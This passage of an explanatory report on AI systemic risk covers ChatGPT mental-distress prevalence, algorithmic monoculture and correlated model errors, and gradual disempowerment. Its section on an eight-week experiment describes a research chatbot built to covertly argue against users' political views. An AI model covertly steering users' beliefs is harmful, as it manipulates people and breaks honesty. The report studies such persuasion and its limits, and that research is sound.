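| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

*ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* does the same multiplication for the first two rows. The rows can't be added to get a total number of people, because the same person may show more than one sign.

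OpenAI called such conversations extremely rare, and as a proportion they are. At the same rates, a company with ten thousand users would expect about seven people a week to show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Its staff could perhaps review every case, while OpenAI's staff would have to review more than half a million a week.

These figures measure how many users show the signs, not how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Some users were ill before they opened the app, and some may have opened it because they were ill. As OpenAI notes, mental distress exists in every society, so any service with this many users will have many in distress. Some of them probably got useful help. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know what would have happened to the same people without ChatGPT, which is difficult to establish.

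The prevalence figures are also uncertain. OpenAI says that its detection system has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. When a condition is rare, false alarms can make up a large share of the people flagged, even if the error rate is low. Suppose 400,000 of 800 million users were in a psychotic or manic crisis, and the system caught 80 per cent of them, or 320,000. If it also wrongly flagged 0.03 per cent of everyone else, that would add about 240,000 people. The total would be 560,000, or 0.07 per cent of users, and more than two-fifths of the people flagged would not be in crisis. The error rates in this example are invented.

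A better measure of the danger would start with how often the model responds badly to people in distress. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had made responses that fell short of its own standards 65 per cent less frequent in conversations about severe mental health symptoms. It reported a similar reduction in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It did not say how common such responses still were in everyday use. If one in a hundred of the 1.2 million people in the second row got a bad answer, that would be 12,000 people a week. Reach also helps the provider reduce harm, since one update can improve the answers for everyone at once.

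### An eight-week test of covert persuasion

A large experiment has now tested part of Röttger and colleagues' central claim, which is about beliefs. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, people in one of these two groups each had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind.

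Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely opinions vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would shift the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The 1-point shift could easily be chance, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. The covert effect on the full set of questions was only just statistically significant.

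One reason for the small effect is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks it had mentioned the subject to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but 40 per cent still never saw a mention. The effect was also small among people who did receive the arguments, at an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject were no more persuaded than the rest.

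These findings give sceptics of the reach view considerable support. Velez and colleagues paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and chose a topic on which few Americans have firm opinions, yet they still found very little effect. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this might lose some of its reach. Political conversations are also rare in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with its Claude chatbot in late September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections.

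Supporters can reply that one point is enough to decide a close vote. If every voter used the same chatbot, an extra point would pass a proposal that had 49.6 per cent support. Velez and colleagues also accept that an effect this small could matter in a close election. But the one-point figure doesn't translate directly into votes, because the chatbot argued against each person's existing view. A company campaigning for basic income would push everyone in the same direction, and people who already supported it would have little room to move.

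Open conversations may be the better reason to worry about reach. If one user in twenty had a conversation that moved their opinion by 21 points, the average shift across all users would be about one point, roughly the same as from eight weeks of covert persuasion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found open persuasion effective. It tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But the effect may be smaller outside a survey, because people who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot probably have firmer opinions than people who do it for a study. The 21-point shift was also measured straight after the conversation, and some of it may fade.

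Röttger and colleagues describe an intermediate case, in which a model gives slanted answers when people raise a subject themselves. Velez and colleagues came closer to testing this in a smaller test before their main experiment. They asked participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favourable view and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. This is probably the best evidence here for the reach view, although the researchers paid people to have the conversation. Neither test covers stereotypes or cultural bias, which can appear in non-political conversations.

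### Would a reach test distract from graver risks?

Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that a test based on reach could bring weaker models into the class, place duties on more companies and dilute the law's focus on what some people see as the most critical risks. Regulators would need experts on bias as well as on weapons and hacking, all paid from the same budget. Emphasising bias could also make the law more controversial in countries that regard bias as a political question. Röttger and colleagues list these drawbacks but don't try to weigh them.

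The number of models that a user threshold would add is probably its smallest problem. Röttger and colleagues expect a few models to have many millions of users and most to have very few, so a threshold in the millions would add only a handful. Some of those would be in the class anyway because of their training compute.

A limited budget is a more serious concern. If an official can check only whether a model helps people make viruses or whether it stereotypes nurses, the virus check should come first. The reach view's concession supports this, since a harm that can't plausibly become a catastrophe can usually wait a few months. But that justifies delaying work on the lesser harm, not ignoring it for good. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* describes a similar temptation in drug prevention, where programmes for high-risk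 individuals are attractive because they concentrate on the people who seem most likely to benefit. Rose thought that protecting high-risk individuals and reducing everyone's risk were not usually in competition, but he was writing about medicine, and a small regulator may well have to choose.

The duties are also a poor match for risks that come from reach. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that protecting a model against theft does little about bias, though they think the general duties to assess and report risks would work for both. It would make more sense to give widely used models their own duties, such as regular bias tests and access for outside researchers. The Digital Services Act already does some of this for the largest services, but it would miss a model built into thousands of smaller products, each with fewer than 45 million users, even if together they reached more people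 than ChatGPT's search function does.

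## The view that systemic risk comes from shared dependence on similar models

Thousands of small products can fail at the same time because they all run on the same general-purpose model, even if each has too few users to concern a regulator. On this view, the danger is that many institutions, such as banks, hospitals or employers, rely on one model for the same kind of decision. If the model breaks or makes a mistake, they all fail at once from that shared cause, which is called a correlated failure. Researchers borrow the word "monoculture" from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every field has the same variety of wheat. In AI, it means that many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on different models that make the same mistakes.

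### Five sources of trouble in finance

Economists who study banking have the most experience with this problem. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) list five sources of systemic risk in finance and ask how AI could add to each. They wrote the report for the scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system as a whole.

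| Source of risk | What it means | How AI could add to it |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity mismatch | Banks owe money that customers can withdraw at any time, but have lent much of it out for years | News of a flaw in a popular model makes investors rush to sell whatever it had recommended |
| Common exposure | Many institutions face the same danger | Banks that use one model misjudge the same loans |
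| Interconnectedness | One institution's losses become another's | A few AI providers become hubs that everyone is connected to |
| Lack of substitutes | Very few suppliers offer a critical service | A bank can't quickly replace a provider that has a breakdown |
| Leverage | Borrowed money makes booms and busts larger | Similar models react to bad news in the same way, and faster |

Concentration means that a few providers supply the models behind thousands of companies' products, largely because developing a new model costs so much. Uniformity means that institutions using similar models make similar mistakes and react alike to news. Either can occur without the other. Two banks may use the same provider for unrelated tasks, so an outage stops both tasks but the banks don't make the same bad decisions. Or they may use different providers whose models misjudge the same customers.

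Speed makes both problems harder to contain. Automated trading has already caused flash crashes, in which prices collapse within minutes, as in the US stock-futures market on 6 May 2010. Cecchetti and colleagues note that these crashes have done limited damage so far, because prices soon recovered and few institutions suffered. They worry that AI could make other parts of the financial system react just as quickly.

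In their scheme, concentration and uniformity each add to four of the five sources. But they don't estimate how strong these links are, so the scheme is more useful as a list of things to investigate than as a measure of danger. They also had little recent data on how banks use AI. In the 2023 survey they rely on, most of the 85 EU banks were neither using AI nor planning to use it soon. Some of the uniformity is older than AI, because risk managers learn the same theory from the same textbooks and four companies sell more than half of all financial risk-management systems.

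The report's example of a supplier that is hard to replace comes from outside AI. In July 2024 (the report gives the year as 2025), the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update. It disabled millions of Windows computers around the world, and people had to repair each one by hand. The computers failed together because they had the same supplier, not because they infected one another. Other companies sold security software, but customers couldn't change supplier in the middle of a breakdown.

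An AI provider could cause the same kind of failure with a bad update or an outage. A shared error of judgement would be harder to notice, because every product would still appear to work.

### Ten failures a year, on average

The thousand clinics from the beginning of this report each had a one per cent chance of losing their software in a given year. They either failed separately or all together, but most real cases are somewhere in between. Statisticians measure where a case falls with a correlation, r, which is 0 if one clinic's failure doesn't change the chance of another's and 1 if all of them always fail together.

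Count each clinic as 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. If the chance of failure is p, the variance of a single clinic's result is p(1 − p). (Variance is the standard deviation squared.) The variance of the total is the sum of these n separate variances, plus a term of r × p(1 − p) for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of clinics:

Variance of total failures = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

The average, np, doesn't depend on r. With a thousand clinics, even a small correlation changes the spread a lot, because there are almost a million ordered pairs.

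| Correlation (r) | Average failures a year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 |

The standard deviation doesn't describe a typical year. With a correlation of 0.1, for example, five or six clinics might fail in each of 49 years out of 50, and about 230 in the remaining year. Someone who had watched these clinics for twenty years would probably conclude that they were safer than the independent ones.

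Whether the harm is local or systemic depends on whether the remaining clinics can take in the patients of those that fail. Suppose they have room for the patients of up to 50 failed clinics. If clinics fail independently, that is almost always enough, and patients lose little more than travel time. If they tend to fail together, the patients of about 180 clinics have nowhere to go in the bad year. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but each failure does more harm once the spare capacity runs out.

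A larger system doesn't solve the problem. With 100,000 independent clinics, the average would be 1,000 failures a year and the standard deviation only about 31, so a health service could predict the number closely and plan for it. At a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation would be about 3,100, three times the average. This is why insurers readily cover house fires but are much more careful about earthquakes.

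### When a better algorithm makes both firms worse off

A shared algorithm can also do harm without breaking down. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same group of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it.

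Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm's ranking does so 60 per cent. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires. The calculation uses the Mallows model, one of the paper's ranking models, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order.

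| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own ranking | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| The algorithm | 6.41 | 6.19 |

Each firm gets a better result with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each averages 6.19, slightly less than the 6.21 each would average if the algorithm didn't exist.

There are two reasons for this. When both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second has to take the next name on the same list, which may be wrong, instead of assessing the remaining candidates independently. And if the first firm chooses more accurately, it leaves weaker candidates for the second. A firm that adopts the algorithm therefore benefits from its own better choice but makes its competitor worse off.

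The general proof begins with an algorithm exactly as accurate as a firm's own ranking. If one firm uses it, the other does better by ranking independently. As the algorithm improves, this advantage shrinks until the second firm does equally well with either method. At that point, each of two firms sharing the algorithm does exactly as well as a firm that makes its own ranking against a competitor using the algorithm. Both do worse than if neither used it, because a competitor relying on its own, less accurate ranking leaves better candidates behind. If the algorithm then improves very slightly, both firms will choose it and still be worse off than before it existed.

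The result depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. It always holds in the Mallows model. But Kleinberg and Raghavan describe another standard model in which sharing a ranking makes no difference, and some cases in which a firm does better by using the same ranking as its competitor. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the firms, they should all use it.

The losses in their examples are also small. In one, the two firms together do about 4 per cent worse. In another, with three firms, the average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. They can construct cases in which a gain turns into a loss, but *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, a 2026 paper on a similar hiring market, proves that firms acting in their own interest always do at least half as well as the best possible arrangement. It concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets.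 Half would still be a terrible result, but it is the worst case, and most losses should be much smaller.

This is a harm of monoculture, and firms could easily overlook it because nothing visibly goes wrong. But a labour market in which firms hire slightly worse candidates isn't close to breaking down, so the result gives only limited support to the claim that shared models are a systemic risk.

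### Rejected by everyone

The consequences may be much worse for an individual applicant. Kyle Behm, an American job seeker, received repeated rejections and eventually learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm. It had apparently detected signs of his mental health condition and marked him down for it.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) study what happens when every decision-maker rejects the same people. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject one qualified applicant in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one qualified applicant in 100,000 gets five wrong rejections (0.1⁵). If all five use the same model, one in ten gets all five. They hypothesize that sharing a component, such as training data, is enough to make outcomes more alike, even if decision-makers don't share a whole model. Their tests broadly supported this, although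 the results were mixed for foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that this worry is mostly mistaken, at least for hiring. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper.) If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people will be left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. When firms share an algorithm, an applicant whom the first firm narrowly turns down is at the top of the next firm's list. Monoculture changes who is left without a job, but Hedden and Raghavan see no general reason to expect that it leaves out more people, or that it is more likely to exclude a whole race or gender.

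The argument about numbers holds only when the number of places is fixed. The number of correct diagnoses, for example, is not fixed. If three hospitals use the same model and it misses a patient's cancer, nobody else gets a correct diagnosis in exchange. Likewise, if every bank uses the same fraud filter and it wrongly blocks a customer's account, nobody else gains access to an account in exchange.

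Even with a fixed number of jobs, it may matter if the same people lose every time. An applicant rejected because of a flaw in a shared algorithm will keep being rejected until somebody fixes it, while one rejected through bad luck might succeed next year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that firms often change their algorithms and that algorithms can behave randomly, but this helps the applicant only if the changes happen to remove the flaw.

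### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If rival models failed on different questions, institutions could protect themselves by choosing different providers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do fail on different questions, using three sets of answers. Two sets came from public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on multiple-choice questions. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, and on Stanford University's Helm, 71 models answered 14,042. For the third set, 20 models judged how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions.

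The comparison covered only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, so that models would not count as similar just because both were accurate. On Helm, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

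Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from a smaller company called Writer gave the same answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. Nearly all the models date from 2024 or earlier. If the pattern has continued, today's much more accurate models may be even more alike, but confirming this would take new measurements.

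Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. If twenty firms chose at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75 to the power of 20). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Any sensible employer would presumably have rejected some of those applicants, so shared mistakes do not explain all of the difference.

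In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person, and the results were more mixed. The firms did worst when they all used the same model, since they were less likely to hire the strongest applicants. But the applicants they did hire got jobs they liked better, because a person at the top of everyone's list can choose between offers. The firms did best when each used the latest model from one of five companies, even though those models were more alike than a random selection, apparently because accuracy helped them more than diversity did.

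Shared errors also weaken a safeguard that many developers use, which is to have one model check another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that the checking model scores weaker models too highly because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. A hospital that uses a second model to check the first would therefore catch fewer mistakes than it expected.

### Three forecasters who count as one

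In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimate the probability of "yes" on 568 real-world questions with known answers from the forecasting website Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and it barely changed when Spiro removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen during training.

The bracketed term in the clinic formula, 1 + (n − 1)r, also shows how much a second or third opinion adds. For three models with r = 0.77, dividing 3 by 1 + 2 × 0.77 gives about 1.2, so averaging all three is as good as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters. (Spiro gives 1.3, but the formula doesn't support that figure.) Someone who consults three companies' chatbots therefore gets little more than one opinion.

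That may be too pessimistic, because some of the correlation comes from the way Spiro measures errors. When something happens that everyone thought unlikely, all forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even if they share no information. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, which suggests that the models really are more alike, but that range comes from a different study with different questions.

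The danger to society also depends on whether people adopt the models' errors. Spiro tested this on 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict, but they also moved towards the correct answer. Once Spiro allowed for that, the models' remaining influence was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

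This is weak evidence that people resist the models' errors. The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Spiro estimated. It also used the first forecast after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old and many forecasters had probably never used it for this purpose. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually good, and the crowd's error score was about half that of the best model. They therefore have more reason to distrust a model's answer than an office worker who asks a chatbot about next year's interest rates.

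Spiro also compared the subjects on which models and people predicted "yes" too readily. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87 across five subjects, and Spiro concludes that the models probably learned these biases from human writing. Five subjects are too few to establish this, but it seems plausible. If it is true, consulting a chatbot would often confirm a mistake the person was already inclined to make.

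### How much agreement is too much?

All these findings compare the models' agreement with a baseline, the amount of agreement assumed for independent models. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that the choice of baseline can determine the result. Garg also worked on *Correlated Errors*, so this is partly a criticism of his earlier work.

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they should both be right 64 per cent of the time and both wrong 4 per cent, so they agree on 68 per cent. Now suppose half the questions are easy, and each model gets 95 per cent of them right, while the other half are hard, and each gets 65 per cent right. Their overall accuracy is still 80 per cent, but even if their mistakes are independent within each half, they now agree on 72.5 per cent, and a researcher who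 ignored difficulty would report the extra agreement as monoculture.

When Jo and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, the excess agreement between models on Helm shrank dramatically, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample has the same blind spot, the questions it affects just look hard, so monoculture is hardest to detect when it is most complete. They showed this with OpenAI's models, which appeared to have almost no excess correlation when analysed alone. The similarity between them became visible once other companies' models were added.

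They leave open whether the HELM models are a monoculture, but they do find some monoculture among the more varied models on Hugging Face. Those models fall into two groups that seem to reflect who built the models and from what. Differences in difficulty don't explain the grouping.

If every hospital's model misses the same rare disease, the cause may be shared training data or the difficulty of recognising the disease. The patients are equally sick either way, but the cause matters for deciding what to do. If the disease is hard to recognise, a more varied set of models would have missed it too, and doctors might have done no better. Buying from different providers helps only to the extent that some of their models would have got the answer right.

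### The case for sharing a model

Even complete monoculture can be worthwhile if the shared model is reliable enough. Suppose the thousand clinics replace their own software, which has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year at each clinic, with one shared model that has a 0.1 per cent chance. The average number of clinics losing their software each year falls from ten to one, but about once in a thousand years they all lose it on the same day. Many health services would probably accept that, especially if they kept paper procedures as a backup. It would be less wise to accept it if the provider had only promised the lower failure rate, since nobody can observe the model for long enough to confirm it.

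A shared model can also be easier to correct. Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination may be easier to find in one algorithm than in the combined results of ninety, and a single correction then reaches everyone who uses it. This doesn't always work. CrowdStrike's faulty update reached millions of computers automatically, but the repair didn't, because the computers were no longer running properly. By contrast, providers that run AI models on their own servers can return all customers to the previous version at once, provided they have noticed the fault.

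Firms could also combine several algorithms into one that they all use. Hedden and Raghavan simulated a market with 1,000 candidates and found that firms did best when they all shared the average of their separate estimates. Firms that each used their own estimate did almost as well, and firms that shared one ordinary algorithm did clearly worse. Averaging works because the firms still collect separate information before combining it, but this is expensive, and Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether it is practical. A combined algorithm can also still fail for every firm at once.

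They are most convinced by the objection that a monoculture may stop learning. If the first few recruiters ignore a good candidate's profile, a hiring platform may treat this as a sign of low quality and stop showing it to others, so the mistake goes undetected. Recruiters who each know less and look in different places are more likely to try someone unfamiliar.

Hedden and Raghavan focus on exclusion, people's ability to improve their own chances, and information. Their arguments do little to address a sudden failure of the shared algorithm, which is what bank supervisors fear most. Someone could agree with almost everything they say about hiring and still not want every bank to use the same model to decide when to sell.

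### Keeping failures apart

Financial supervisors have little control over how similar the models are, because AI providers aren't financial institutions and most are outside the EU. Cecchetti and colleagues therefore concentrate on helping the financial system survive a joint failure. They suggest recalibrating how much capital and easily sold assets banks must hold, and improving the circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast. In the clinic example, this would mean adding spare capacity without changing the correlation. Such buffers work even if no one has identified the shared flaw in advance.

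Developers could also try to make their models' errors less correlated. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether a developer with one dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same person. The most reliable method is to train each model on separate data. If a model trained this way has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a particular applicant, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that three such models will all misjudge that applicant.

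When models are trained on the same data, whether they all fail the same applicant depends on the cause of the error. Training usually involves some chance, such as the random settings a model starts with. If an error comes from that chance, the developer can train again on the same data and may get a model that judges the applicant correctly. Cohen and colleagues prove that this works well if the learning method is usually right about the applicant and usually gives the same answer on fresh data when the random settings stay the same. Under those conditions, the chance that every model fails falls exponentially with the number of models. But such methods need so much data that dividing the data between the models is usually more efficient.

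If an error comes from a gap in the training data, training more models on the same data won't fix it. Suppose one applicant in a thousand belongs to a group with unusual but good qualifications. A random sample of 1,000 past applicants has a 37 per cent chance of containing nobody from that group, in which case every model trained on the sample may reject all later applicants from the group. To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, the developer needs a sample of about 4,600 applicants.

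These proofs apply to simple yes-or-no decisions, and general-purpose models are much more complicated. But they suggest that a deployer who wants independent opinions should ask where each model's data came from, not just who sells it. Spiro notes that all the major language models learn from large parts of the public internet, so models from three providers may have been trained on mostly the same data. Many products also start from the same pretrained model and differ only in how their makers adapted it. Cohen and colleagues leave a full analysis of that case to future work.

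## The view that systemic risk builds up from many small harms

Other researchers worry about damage that builds up without an obvious failure, such as a thousand clinics losing their software on the same morning. Suppose hospitals find that a chatbot answers most questions about medicines correctly, and each sensibly decides to employ fewer pharmacists. Nobody has misused the model, and it hasn't broken. Ten years later, a faulty medical update arrives, and too few pharmacists are left to catch the mistake. On this view, the systemic risk had been growing for ten years before the update.

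### Harm without a culprit or a fault

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, call this kind of danger structural risk. A technology can change people's incentives so that competent, well-meaning people make more dangerous choices. Analysts usually divided the dangers of AI into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that this division covers only the last step in a chain of causes.

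One historical example is the European railways before the First World War. Because the timetables interlocked, governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis made up largely of defensive decisions into an enormous war, even though the trains ran as intended. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. AI might similarly destabilise nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made nuclear-armed submarines easier to find, a country might escalate early in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

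One way to recognise a structural risk is to ask whether the harm would still have happened if one person or organisation had acted differently. Stopping a malicious user usually prevents the misuse, and a more careful engineer might prevent an accident. But if one hospital kept all its pharmacists, the others would still cut theirs. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

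Real cases often combine accidents with structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. The causes were structural, but the harm was local. Structural risks can also unfold quickly, since a nuclear crisis could be over in an hour. The category of structural risk explains how harm can arise without a culprit, but the claim that small harms build up needs a separate argument.

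### From small harms to collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, provides one. An existential catastrophe is an event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Most writers on AI have imagined a decisive catastrophe, in which an extremely powerful system causes the disaster abruptly. Kasirzadeh adds an accumulative kind, which develops in four steps:

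1. Many AI systems cause separate, fairly minor disruptions, for instance to elections, jobs or computer security.
2. The disruptions spread through the links between the economy, politics and the military.
3. They make one another worse, and each leaves society less able to correct the next.
4. Eventually a shock that society could once have absorbed sets off failures that nobody can stop.

She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Convincing fakes have ruined public debate, surveillance has destroyed trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that might have cooperated are too busy with their own crises. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

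The scenario is a thought experiment that fits the theory rather badly. Losing 40 per cent of jobs isn't a small harm, and blackouts on three continents would be a catastrophe even for a healthy society. A better example would have a trigger that people had survived before, such as a week-long failure of one country's payment system.

### When institutions need people less

Slow decline might also end without a collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which the economy keeps growing but people have less and less say in what happens.

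Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why institutions serve people. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. But institutions also depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who may refuse to cooperate. The researchers think this dependence may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

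If AI does most of the work, companies and governments depend less on people. People earn less, so companies have less reason to make what people want. A government that can fund itself by taxing AI companies loses less when its citizens are poor or badly educated, and automated police won't refuse an order to fire on a crowd. This can happen without any AI system seeking power. Companies and governments that insist on keeping people in charge may lose to faster and cheaper rivals.

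The closest existing comparison is with "rentier states", which are funded mainly by income such as oil revenue. They need less tax from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Norway is a counterexample, since it was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so Norway's case doesn't show what happens when a state no longer needs its people's labour.

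Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy and of political decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. Relative disempowerment would already be a systemic harm by most definitions, although many people might not notice it.

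### When damage keeps growing

Both arguments need harms to make one another worse, damage to build up faster than people repair it, and the usual means of correction to fail. A simple model shows how these premises fit together. Suppose AI causes *h* units of new damage each month, society repairs a share *r* of all outstanding damage, and the outstanding damage causes further damage equal to a share *k* of itself. If *r* is larger than *k*, the total eventually settles at:

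Final damage = h / (r − k)

The table uses invented numbers, with one unit of new damage a month and repair of 10 per cent. Suppose also that society can't cope with more than 60 units, and that a shock adds 45.

| Further damage each month (k) | Damage after two years | Final damage | If the shock comes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 10 | 55 units: society copes |
| 5% | 14 | 20 | 65 units: society breaks |
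| 8% | 19 | 50 | 95 units: society breaks |
| 10% | 24 | No limit | Damage reaches 60 after five years without a shock |

Small harms can therefore continue forever without adding up to much if they don't interact and people keep repairing them. With moderate interaction, the same shock becomes fatal, as in Kasirzadeh's account. Gradual disempowerment is more like the last row, where no shock is needed. Markets, courts and voters can change the result by reducing new damage, weakening the interaction or speeding up repair.

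### Do the harms make one another worse?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that reinforces harm. Feedback can also reduce harm. If fake videos become common, for example, people may stop believing videos, and the next fake will persuade fewer of them. Jedlička slightly overstates the point, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and Kulveit and colleagues discuss whether institutions can restrain one another. But neither account measures which kind of feedback is stronger.

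Kulveit and colleagues answer that institutions influence one another whether or not the effect is good for people. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its money to influence government policy and public attitudes. This shows that harm can spread from one institution to another, but benefits can spread too, as when a healthy court system improves a corrupt market. To show that harm will dominate, they need their separate claim that competition pushes every institution to replace people. That claim is plausible for companies and armies, but harder to believe of families or churches.

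### Is recovery too slow?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that gradual problems are easier to deal with because people can study them as they develop and could use AI to help. Kasirzadeh considers a related objection, that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. But the pandemic supports both sides, since the same connections helped scientists produce vaccines within a year.

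A better reply is that people adapt slowly. Kulveit and colleagues point out that society took decades to become wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media. If AI produces new forms of manipulation every few months, people may still be learning to recognise one form when the next arrives. This is a difficulty for schools and legislatures, but less so for a provider that can correct its model overnight.

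### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička thinks it very unlikely that societies would slide into powerlessness without resisting. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The workers AI threatens today are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. Countries also differ, so a decline in the United States might not happen in the European Union, which has stronger welfare states, or in China, where the government controls the technology more tightly.

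But the machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. Resistance could also do damage if it turned into violent conflict. Kulveit and colleagues add that a remedy may only move the problem. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people stop depending on employers but start depending on a government that doesn't need their taxes. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests that visible emergencies are another obstacle, because they take up officials' attention while slow decline continues. The paper is speculative and is about the middle of the century, but governments already show a similar pattern when they postpone pension reform.

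*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different objection. Even if wages disappear, the people who own the companies and the AI systems will still receive income. If those systems do what their owners want, it is hard to see how the owners would lose control. It is more likely that a few people would become extremely powerful. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs, but those entrepreneurs were also human. The objection is persuasive against the claim that all of humanity will lose its influence. It is a much weaker argument against systemic risk, because a society in which a few thousand owners decide everything has already suffered a society-wide harm.

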